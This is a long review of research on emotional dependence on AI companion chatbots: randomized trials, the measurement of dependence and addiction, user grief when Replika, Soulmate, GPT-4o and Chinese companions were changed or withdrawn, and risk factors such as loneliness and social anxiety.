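The trial cannot show that long chats did the damage, because it randomly assigned people to voice or text but let them choose how long to chat. People who choose to chat for an hour differ from people who stop after five minutes.

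For example, a break-up in the second week could lead someone to chat more and also make them lonelier, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not remove the break-up's effect.

Long chats may still have made some people worse off. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, or give a randomly chosen group a reason to stop earlier.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the links with heavier use were small and that the ChatGPT trial had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but this might have happened without a chatbot.

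Kirk and colleagues found that both warmth and personal topics mattered, while Fang and colleagues found no effect of voice or topic. The two results are compatible. An engaging voice is a milder change than a vector that makes a formal chatbot act like a friend. Fang and colleagues also had half as many participants and measured dependence differently, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

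### Whom people would rather confide in

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from the ChatGPT trial that the first paper did not feature. It covers the same 981 participants, so its findings are not independent evidence. At the start and end of the four weeks, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

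| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Almost no change | Almost no change |

The study assigned conversations at random, so the difference between the groups is reasonable evidence that confiding in ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in it again. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that personal conversations raised people's interest in future AI company. But both results rest on what people said they would prefer, and someone who favours ChatGPT in a questionnaire may still ring their sister after a bad day.

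Shi and colleagues explain the shift as path dependence, in which earlier choices steer later ones. A person who gets a kind reply from ChatGPT learns that it is good at giving them, and turns to it sooner next time. ChatGPT is available at any hour and never seems busy, so friends may begin to look like more trouble.

The paper also argues that people often find this kind of support by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, happens to mention how upset they are, and receives some sympathy along with the draft. This probably happens a lot, since most people who seek support from AI use general assistants. The trial offers less support for this part of the argument. Preferences moved most in the group that the researchers had told to discuss personal matters, so those people did not find support by accident. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal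 topics, who were closest to the person with the email. The best evidence for the idea comes from the open-ended group, whose preferences shifted even though nobody told them to talk about their feelings.

People's preferences can also change without their becoming dependent. In the same trial, the type of conversation had no significant effect on emotional dependence or on how much people socialised. After four weeks, some participants had become more willing to take a problem to ChatGPT, but not measurably more distressed when they couldn't.

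### A companion compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial, unlike the other two, included a group that did something other than use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle and Connections, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing the results. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, and 155 finished.

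Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or people's relationships, but it may have made people want company more. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 among the word-game players. By day 21, the difference was no longer significant.

The researchers also predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial, while 14 (22%) in the chatbot group had kept using Replika. At the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing and 6 were still chatting.

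This is useful evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a companion will hook the average person. But millions of people have made Wordle's short daily puzzle part of their morning, so an activity can be less habit-forming than Wordle and still be quite habit-forming. A habit is also different from dependence, since most people who do a daily puzzle can miss one without distress.

The instructions may also have limited the bond with Replika. For security, the researchers asked participants not to tell it anything sensitive or identifiable. If closeness grows when someone confides and feels heard, this rule left participants with less to confide. They also had not sought out a companion. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study of 28 people who had recently chosen to start using Replika. In surveys and interviews over 12 weeks, those users described relationships that developed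 gradually.

In the 21-day trial, participants who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see human qualities in Replika (correlation 0.40). Those who saw more human qualities in it reported a bigger effect on their social lives (correlation 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, which strengthens its influence on their relationships. In their statistical model, this route accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and feeling an effect.

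They suggest that the chain may be concerning, but the effects people reported were mostly good. The more human Replika seemed to someone, the more they thought it had helped their relationships, but the separate questionnaire on social health showed no such link. People who felt close to the chatbot may have credited it with changes that did not happen. Seeing Replika as human was also not randomly assigned, so the chain remains a plausible explanation rather than an experimental result.

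With two groups of 65, the trial was too small to settle whether a minority becomes dependent. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 people to detect 4 extra cases per 100, a difference this trial would almost certainly have missed.

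## How common dependence is and whether it is an addiction

Estimates of how many users depend on chatbots range from about 0.15% to a third. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers define and measure dependence. Researchers also disagree about whether dependence is an addiction because of these differences.

### What the questionnaires cover

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found little agreement about which statements to include. One questionnaire they examined mixes statements about lost control ("I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"), affection ("ChatGPT is like an intimate friend") and preference ("I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"). It combines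 all the answers into a single score, so preferring ChatGPT to a search engine raises a student's score even if the student has no difficulty stopping.

Other scales have a narrower focus. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven instruments for problematic use, each supported by only a few studies. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, describes a scale that measures attachment instead. The last column below gives examples of people who might score high without having a problem.

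| Scale | What the statements cover | Who might score high without a problem | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (11 items) | Preoccupation, loss of control, harm to daily life | Someone absorbed in a project that needs ChatGPT | Vasiliu |
| LLM Dependence Scale | Trust in the answers; withdrawal, tolerance and impaired functioning | Someone who has checked the answers and found them reliable | Dagnino and colleagues |
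| Dependence on AI scale | Feeling vulnerable, keeping up an image, seeking approval, fear of becoming obsolete | An office worker worried about falling behind colleagues | Dagnino and colleagues |
| AI Attachment Scale (15 items) | Closeness, AI contact in place of human contact, moral regard for the AI | A contented user with plenty of friends | *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* |

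The four-week ChatGPT trial measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and emotional dependence with a separate scale, the ADS-9. Few studies separate the two so clearly. Dagnino and colleagues found six studies that set out to study emotional dependence, but only one mainly measured it. Four used questions about addictive behaviour, and one used a mixture.

### Mistaking enthusiasm for illness

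Many of the scales draw on six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Salience means an activity dominates someone's thoughts, and mood modification means they use it to change how they feel. Tolerance means needing more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal is distress when it stops. Conflict covers harm to relationships, work or other goals, and relapse means going back to the activity after trying to quit.

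Enthusiasts show some of these signs too. A new runner may think about running while she is at work, run to cheer herself up and go further every month. She would score high on the first three components, but few people would call her ill.

Suppose a scale has one question for each component, scored from 1 to 5, and researchers call anyone with 18 points or more addicted. A keen user who scores 5 on salience, mood modification and tolerance and 1 on everything else has 18 points. So does a user who scores 1 on those three components and 5 on withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Only the second user has lost control and is suffering for it, but both are classed as addicted. Researchers can avoid this mistake by requiring evidence of harm or lost control, whatever the total.

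Borrowed scales are especially prone to this problem because they were designed for other activities. Researchers have adapted questions about social media, smartphones and computers, and one study of Replika users included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Dagnino and colleagues object that most scales "presuppose rather than test" that problematic AI use resembles gambling, gaming or social media addiction. If every question is about symptoms of addiction, a high score will look like addiction whatever caused it.

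Tools also differ from games in that people have practical reasons to use them more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes an example, a study in which chatbot dependence had no significant overall link with mental well-being. The two were directly linked only among people who mainly used chatbots to look things up, and those people reported more favourable outcomes. If the scale had picked out people in trouble, higher scores should have been linked to worse well-being.

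### Estimates from questionnaires

The largest estimate for teenagers comes from a Chinese study that Vasiliu describes. It classed 17% of 5,057 adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24% of 3,843 a semester later. The researchers adapted their scale from one for smartphone addiction. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of AI into ordinary schoolwork, and some may reflect who stayed in the study, since the second sample was about a quarter smaller.

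A survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe found addictive patterns in 32.7%. Students reported about 18 interactions with AI a day, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite harm to their studies. The last two are more worrying than enthusiasm or frequent use, but they mostly concern academic work.

Neither figure is a good estimate of emotional dependence, and neither applies to users in general. Of the 37 studies Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, more than half recruited college or university students, 17 took place in China, and almost all relied on self-reports.

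### What OpenAI found in its users' conversations

A company can study what people do with its chatbot as well as what they report. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, they had a language model classify the transcripts instead of reading them. The model checked, for example, whether a user had sought emotional support or ChatGPT had called them by a pet name.

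The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

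Emotional use was concentrated among a small share of power users. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given kind of emotional content rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

That top tenth is about 600 people from a group selected for heavy use, so the result doesn't mean that a tenth of ChatGPT users are emotionally involved with it. Voice users are also unusual, since in a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most kinds of emotional content were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. Because the researchers ranked people separately for each kind of content, the people who sought support most often may not be the ones who heard the most pet names.

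Emotional content is also different from dependence. A woman might talk to ChatGPT about her father's death for a month, then stop without difficulty when she felt better. The researchers followed power users for up to three months. Most users' conversations changed little or became less emotional, but a small group's became more emotional. The researchers could not tell from the records whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

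### The weekly share and what it means in people

OpenAI later estimated that, across ChatGPT as a whole, about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Its guidelines for "emotional reliance" describe exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to dependence than to ordinary fondness.

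ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

The percentage would be higher among people who use ChatGPT for emotional support, since the 800 million users include those who only want help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets. If a tenth of all users sought emotional support, for example, 1.2 million would be 1.5% of that group.

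OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose 1,500 of every million users have this kind of attachment. A detector that finds 90% of them will flag 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will add nearly 1,000 people. More than four in ten of its flags will then be wrong, and the estimated share of users with this attachment will be 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

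The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate. Software can detect only what shows up in messages, so it could miss someone who chats about films every night while neglecting their family. The estimate covers a single week, and if different people show signs in different weeks, many more than 1.2 million would show them over a year.

OpenAI's 0.15% and the Chinese study's 24% measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of emotional attachment in one week of ChatGPT conversations with users of all kinds, while the Chinese researchers asked teenagers about their use of AI in general. No one has yet published an estimate, based on clinical interviews, of the share of companion chatbot users who are dependent.

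### Whether the companion's role matters

People may want different things from a chatbot girlfriend than from a chatbot coach. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They grouped these into ten chatbot roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher, coach and guardian. They then matched the harms people described to Griffiths' six components of addiction.

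Romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Coaches and guardians were more often associated with disruption to the user's life (25% and 19%), including damage to offline relationships and personal goals.

People may give a coach more authority over their decisions. It is equally possible that people look for a coach when their lives are already in disorder, or that people with a coach have clearer goals and so write more about failing to meet them. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it did not follow users over time or assign them roles.

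The researchers inferred every sign of addiction from the text of the posts, without interviewing or diagnosing anyone. They also changed some of Griffiths' labels, replacing "tolerance" with "attachment to chatbot". Tolerance means needing more of an activity over time, but a person can be deeply attached to a companion and still talk to it for the same half-hour every evening. Some of the attachment reported for romantic partners may therefore be ordinary affection counted as a symptom.

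About 91% of the posts came from the communities for Replika and Character.AI, and the Character.AI posts were already popular with other members. Dramatic stories may attract more votes than posts about pleasant chats, so they may be overrepresented. The percentages show what people wrote about each role, not how likely a user of a coach or a romantic companion is to become addicted.

### The case for calling it an addiction

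Some users describe their own chatbot use in terms that closely match addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the attraction is endless information. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments. Users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities and that they had failed to quit. "Genie" in the paper's title refers to the chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want for almost no effort.

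These accounts are evidence that some people feel unable to stop, but they cannot show how common this is, because Shen and colleagues chose posts relevant to addiction. Only one of the three types centres on companionship, so a single label could cover people with quite different problems.

Vasiliu describes the clinical case of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on an idol he admired. He then created five virtual lovers, all based on her, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters and ruled out romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

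His use was clearly harmful, but he got better while still talking to chatbot characters, which suggests that the romantic fantasy mattered more than the chatting itself. One case can't show whether he had a new disorder or was expressing infatuation and depression in a new way.

Experiments can test how much people want something by giving them a choice of rewards. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá in which, under some conditions, using AI tools was more reinforcing than money. This is better evidence of how much people want to use AI than a questionnaire answer, though a student with an essay due might want an AI tool for practical reasons.

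Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that a behavioural addiction framework could help explain how intensive chatbot use harms vulnerable people, including by contributing to psychotic symptoms in rare cases. Their article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations. It proposes a way to study the problem but does not show that the addiction exists.

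Diagnostic manuals already recognise some addictions that don't involve a drug. The World Health Organization's manual includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The American manual recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. Chatbot addiction could also come to be recognised, but it lacks the agreed criteria that clinicians can apply to gaming disorder.

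### The case against

Two reviews from 2026 conclude that the evidence does not yet support calling this dependence an addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies. They found that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but the studies showed neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. In their view, involvement with social AI varies widely and does not follow one path from warm feelings to a disorder.

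*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) covers 51 publications, 22 of which contain direct evidence about users. Yan judged that none of the 22 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Yan argues that frequent use, reliance or attachment should count as dependence only if a person has lost some control or come to harm.

The reviews differ on what counts as attachment. Yan uses the word to mean emotional closeness and accepts that users feel it. Impram and colleagues require all four signs from attachment theory.

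De Freitas, whose argument the HBS AI Institute summarises, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same signs, though he too considers the evidence for a secure base tentative. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is enough for a bond to clearly show some of the signs.

Neither review team kept full records of its searches, so other researchers cannot repeat them exactly. Yan selected and judged every study alone and left out preprints, which may exclude some of the newest experiments. Twelve studies are also few for a field that grew so quickly. Most importantly, the lack of good evidence for addiction does not show that nobody is addicted.

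*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) supports the idea of a spectrum. It analysed survey answers from 467 adults who used AI socially and found five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical and emotional motives often went together, which helps explain why scales have trouble separating them. But the profiles describe closeness, and people who are very close to a chatbot may or may not lose control of their use.

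Even researchers who accept a spectrum disagree about its boundaries. Vasiliu places dependence between problematic use and addiction, and describes it as a felt need that does not always involve lost control or clear harm. Yan uses the word only when there is lost control or clear harm. A man who feels he needs his nightly chat but sleeps well and sees his friends would be dependent by Vasiliu's definition but not by Yan's.

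### What evidence would settle the dispute

To establish that chatbot addiction exists, researchers would need to identify people who repeatedly fail to control their use and follow them to see whether the pattern lasts and causes harm. Clinicians should interview these people, and records of sleep, work or school attendance would be more convincing than questionnaires alone. Researchers would also need to show that chatbot use explains harm that depression or a general problem with phones and games does not.

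An experiment could test for withdrawal by randomly assigning heavy users to give up either their companion chatbot or a different favourite app for two weeks. Lasting craving and distress in the companion group would support the addiction account, especially if people returned to heavy use despite wanting to stop. Annoyance at losing practical help, such as with writing emails, would not be evidence of addiction.

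Critics would need more than gaps in the existing studies to show that chatbot dependence is not a distinct addiction. Their case would be stronger if large studies found that most people with high dependence scores function well, that their symptoms disappear once they receive treatment for depression, or that heavy users can stop without lasting difficulty.

Attachment needs different tests. Researchers could give people a mildly stressful task and see whether their own companion calms them more than an unfamiliar chatbot with the same abilities. They could then offer a harder task and see whether the companion gives people the confidence to try it, as a secure base should.

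*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss or change of a particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress, after accounting for a person's general dependence on AI. Researchers could study this in users who grieved after companies altered their companions, though grief alone would not distinguish an addiction from an ordinary response to loss.

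## What happens to users when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Since 2023, companies have altered or withdrawn several popular companions, often with little warning. These changes are a rough test of dependence, because people who depend on a companion should become distressed when they lose it. Because companies or regulators chose the timing, changes in users' own lives are unlikely to explain why many became distressed at once.

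### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Until early 2023, paying Replika users could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them. When users tried to start it, their companions now answered, "let's change the subject".

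In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental-health terms, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
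| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had barely changed in the same weeks of 2022, and it did not rise after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the reaction. Some users grieved. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. In 40 of them, users linked their sadness to the total loss of the companion, although they could still open the app and talk to it.

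The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. Posts with mental-health terms became five times as common, but there were only 63 of them, and far more posts mentioned refunds. Many users were reacting at least partly as customers who had lost something they had paid for. Still, forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

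The researchers also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. Among 320 users, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if the companion turned cold and 8 if it stayed the same. Offering the option to go back to the old version lowered the average for a cold companion to 39.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change to their companion or one of two improvements. Better language skills raised mourning only from 14 to 21. Mourning reached 40 when the companion could talk to thousands of people at once and be "deeply in love" with hundreds of them. Users' reactions depended most on what the update meant for the relationship. However, users in these experiments were predicting their reactions and did not actually lose a companion.

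### The closure of Soulmate

A few months after the Replika change, a companion app called Soulmate shut down. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users held digital funerals.

In 2024, Jaime Banks studied users who had lost a companion chatbot. Banks found that they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Those who saw the companion as a personality that could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for something they could not get back.

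Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read about 800 Reddit posts about changed or lost companions. People who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying to repair the companion. One user, who repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot only for the companion to "die" again, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who ended the relationship themselves expressed more closure, though they may have been more ready to let go in the first place.

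### OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model from most users' accounts. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and users described the newer models as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

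Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on "in their workflows" (Daring Fireball, *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry*, 2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement (Willison, 2025). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026), and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

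Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to company figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers and most people use ChatGPT for free.

Two studies looked at what the protesters wanted. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had given their companion a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Of the 31 posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the rest. That is a small group, but the difference suggests that some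 of the anger was about having no choice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. Posts could give two reasons. Those in the emotional group made up only about 15% of all the posts clear enough to classify. A language model classified the posts, so these figures are approximate.

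The Replika change seems to have hurt users more. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two events, in which Replika users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and had a stronger sense that the companion was completely gone. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and wanted the old version back. This fits the idea that users' attachment, and not just the inconvenience, made the change painful.

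### The closures in China in July 2026

In April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but not for adults.

Around that date, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the custom characters that users had built in the companies' assistants, Yuanbao, Doubao and Qianwen. Other companion services kept running with new restrictions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, warn that the timing does not prove the rules required the withdrawals.

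In a study of 89 discussions on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, many users had copied character descriptions and chat histories to another service. Some felt that their companion had returned, while others found that the new character got the facts right but spoke differently, or "remembered" things that had never happened. One user described the move as losing a lover for the second time.

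Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo that posted both before and after Doubao's characters disappeared. Accounts that used more language about companionship, farewells or shared history before the closure later posted more about saving records and rebuilding the character. For every extra ten percentage points of such language, the odds that a later post discussed rebuilding were about 1.5 times as high in one analysis and 1.3 times as high in another. This suggests that attached users wanted a particular companion back, not just another chatbot. However, the posts included news reports and reposts, so they did not always describe the poster's own relationship.

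### Whether grief shows dependence

Grief shows that a bond mattered, but not that it was harmful. People grieve for dogs that were good for them. The separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trial may not indicate harm either, because a woman who loses the chatbot that calmed her panic attacks will suffer whether or not it was also keeping her from her friends.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a man who deleted a role-play app because it was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, although he had a wife and children he loved. Afterwards he felt "empty" and "broken". The time he described spending on the app is better evidence of a problem than his grief is, and his ability to stop suggests that he had not lost all control.

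To judge whether a bond with a companion does harm, researchers need to study it while it lasts. Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues did this in *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), a study of emotional dependence on Replika that predates the removal of erotic role-play. They reported harms to mental health and found that some users felt they had to look after Replika's own needs and emotions. Unlike someone who relies on a search engine, a user who feels this way may keep chatting out of guilt, even when the chats make them unhappy.

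De Freitas and colleagues call this kind of evidence anecdotal and point out that people who were already struggling may have been more likely to use Replika. But unlike before-and-after counts of angry posts, the accounts show how dependence could cause harm.

Forum posts also come from a small and unusual group, since users who weren't bothered by a change had little reason to post. The Replika study covered 3,784 posters, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users that the company reported.

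The people who post most are not always the most attached, though. The 114 accounts that Ling and Zou followed averaged 15 posts before the closure, compared with fewer than two for the accounts they could not follow. Yet the frequent posters used relationship language in a smaller share of their posts, 26% compared with 35%. Some of them may have cared more about the campaign than about a companion.

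Researchers know least about what happens later, when lasting harm would become visible. Yuan and colleagues selected 34 posts from after the shutdown, but 14 had disappeared before they could collect the discussions, compared with 10 of the 56 posts from before it.

Closures announced in advance allow a better test. Doubao's users had 11 days' notice, and GPT-4o's had about two weeks. Researchers could have used that time to ask people about their sleep, mood, friendships and control over their use, then repeated the questions for several months afterward and compared the answers with those of users whose companion stayed online. If people who had struggled to control their use ended up better off, the companion had probably been harming them. If they stayed worse off, they might have been dependent or lost useful support, so researchers would also need to know what other help they had.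 None of the studies of these closures measured users' well-being in this way.

### The company's power over the bond

Users attached to a companion want that particular companion, and usually only one company can supply it. If they dislike a new version, they can't simply switch to another product as they could with a word processor. Some apps exploit the bond with messages that discourage users from leaving, but even a company that never does this controls the companion's price, features and personality.

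When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, people who had used it for free had to pay $20 a month to get it back (Windows Central, *It Makes Me Uneasy*, 2025). When De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika, it charged $19.99 a month or $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. Lifetime subscribers tended to feel closer to their companions, and those who joined before February 2023 had paid in advance for a relationship that the company could suddenly change.

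A company can also change a companion's personality in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu notes that OpenAI had also presented lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o. So a company can weaken an attachment it considers harmful, and users may experience that as a loss.

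Leaving a service is difficult even for people who save everything, because a copied chat history does not bring back the model that produced it. Running a model at home gives users more control but requires a suitable computer and technical skill. Wu cites research suggesting that people who cannot take their data elsewhere have less bargaining power when a service changes or its price rises. China's new rules require companies to let users copy their chat histories, but they don't require a format that another service can use.

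The company may also influence where users go next. Doubao's closure notice pointed those who wanted to create new characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance product. Some users suspected a commercial motive, though Yuan and colleagues had no evidence of the company's reasons.

The law offers users limited protection. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal article, notes that consumer law may protect people if a companion puts undue pressure on them. Otherwise, the law places few restrictions on companions as long as the company discloses that they are artificial and they work as advertised.

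Attached users have some power, because they complain loudly and cancel subscriptions. Both Replika and OpenAI gave way to them, but on the companies' terms. Replika restored the old companions only for people who had joined before February 2023, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only another six months.

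## Loneliness, social anxiety and other risk factors

Most people who use a chatbot for company do not become dependent on it, and researchers have tried to find out how those who do differ from the rest. A trait may draw people to chatbots, make them more likely to depend on one, or leave them worse off for using it, but a trait that has one of these effects doesn't always have the others. For example, loneliness could lead many people to try a companion without making it harder for them to stop. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that question people only once, which can't show whether the trait or the dependence came first.

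### Loneliness

Lonely people have more to gain from feeling heard. If a companion chatbot is the only one that asks how their day went, they may find it harder to give up than someone who has family to talk to.

SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for at least a month. Of these, 90% reported loneliness, and 30 (3%) said, without being prompted, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those 30 students may have relied on it heavily and still benefited from it.

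For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities of companion chatbot users. They measured dependence with six statements on problems such as failed attempts to cut down, irritability when the chatbot was unavailable, and putting it ahead of real people. They also asked how well the chatbot met users' needs to feel free, capable and connected.

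Loneliness was only weakly correlated with dependence (0.19), accounting for about 4% of the variation in it. Even this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how human the companion seemed and how well it met users' needs. Seeming human had a much stronger correlation with dependence (0.56), but the two measures overlapped. The questions about seeming human covered understanding, and one of the dependence statements was about feeling that the companion "really understands me as a person".

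Users whose companion chatbot met more of their needs tended to be more dependent on it, and loneliness appeared to strengthen this link. An increase of one standard deviation in met needs was associated with an increase in dependence of 0.41 standard deviations among lonelier users and 0.23 among less lonely ones.

This result is fragile because it depends heavily on 83 people who used a mixture of other platforms. Among the 583 users of the five companion apps named in the survey, the amplifying effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

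Some evidence also suggests that lonely people benefit most. Liu, Shih and colleagues cite a large survey of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions tended to have higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the very lonely. This is consistent with the idea that loneliness makes dependence more likely, since the people who get the most comfort from a companion may also find it hardest to do without.

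### Social anxiety

People with social anxiety are persistently afraid that others will judge them badly. A chatbot removes much of what they fear about conversation. It doesn't frown or gossip, and the user can take ten minutes over a reply or leave halfway through without offending anyone. That relief could also keep the anxiety going, because someone who always takes their worries to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover that a colleague would respond kindly.

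Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience*, surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China and found a strong correlation (0.62) between social anxiety and dependence. Social anxiety alone accounted for 39% of the differences in dependence.

However, their scale covers relying on chatbots for information and everyday decisions as well as emotional support, and the researchers warn that a high score doesn't imply addiction or harm. An employee who asks ChatGPT how to claim expenses because she is nervous about asking her manager might score high without any emotional bond. The researchers also did not measure loneliness or adjust for age, so either could explain part of the link. People having a bad week may have given gloomier answers to every question, which would also make the correlation larger.

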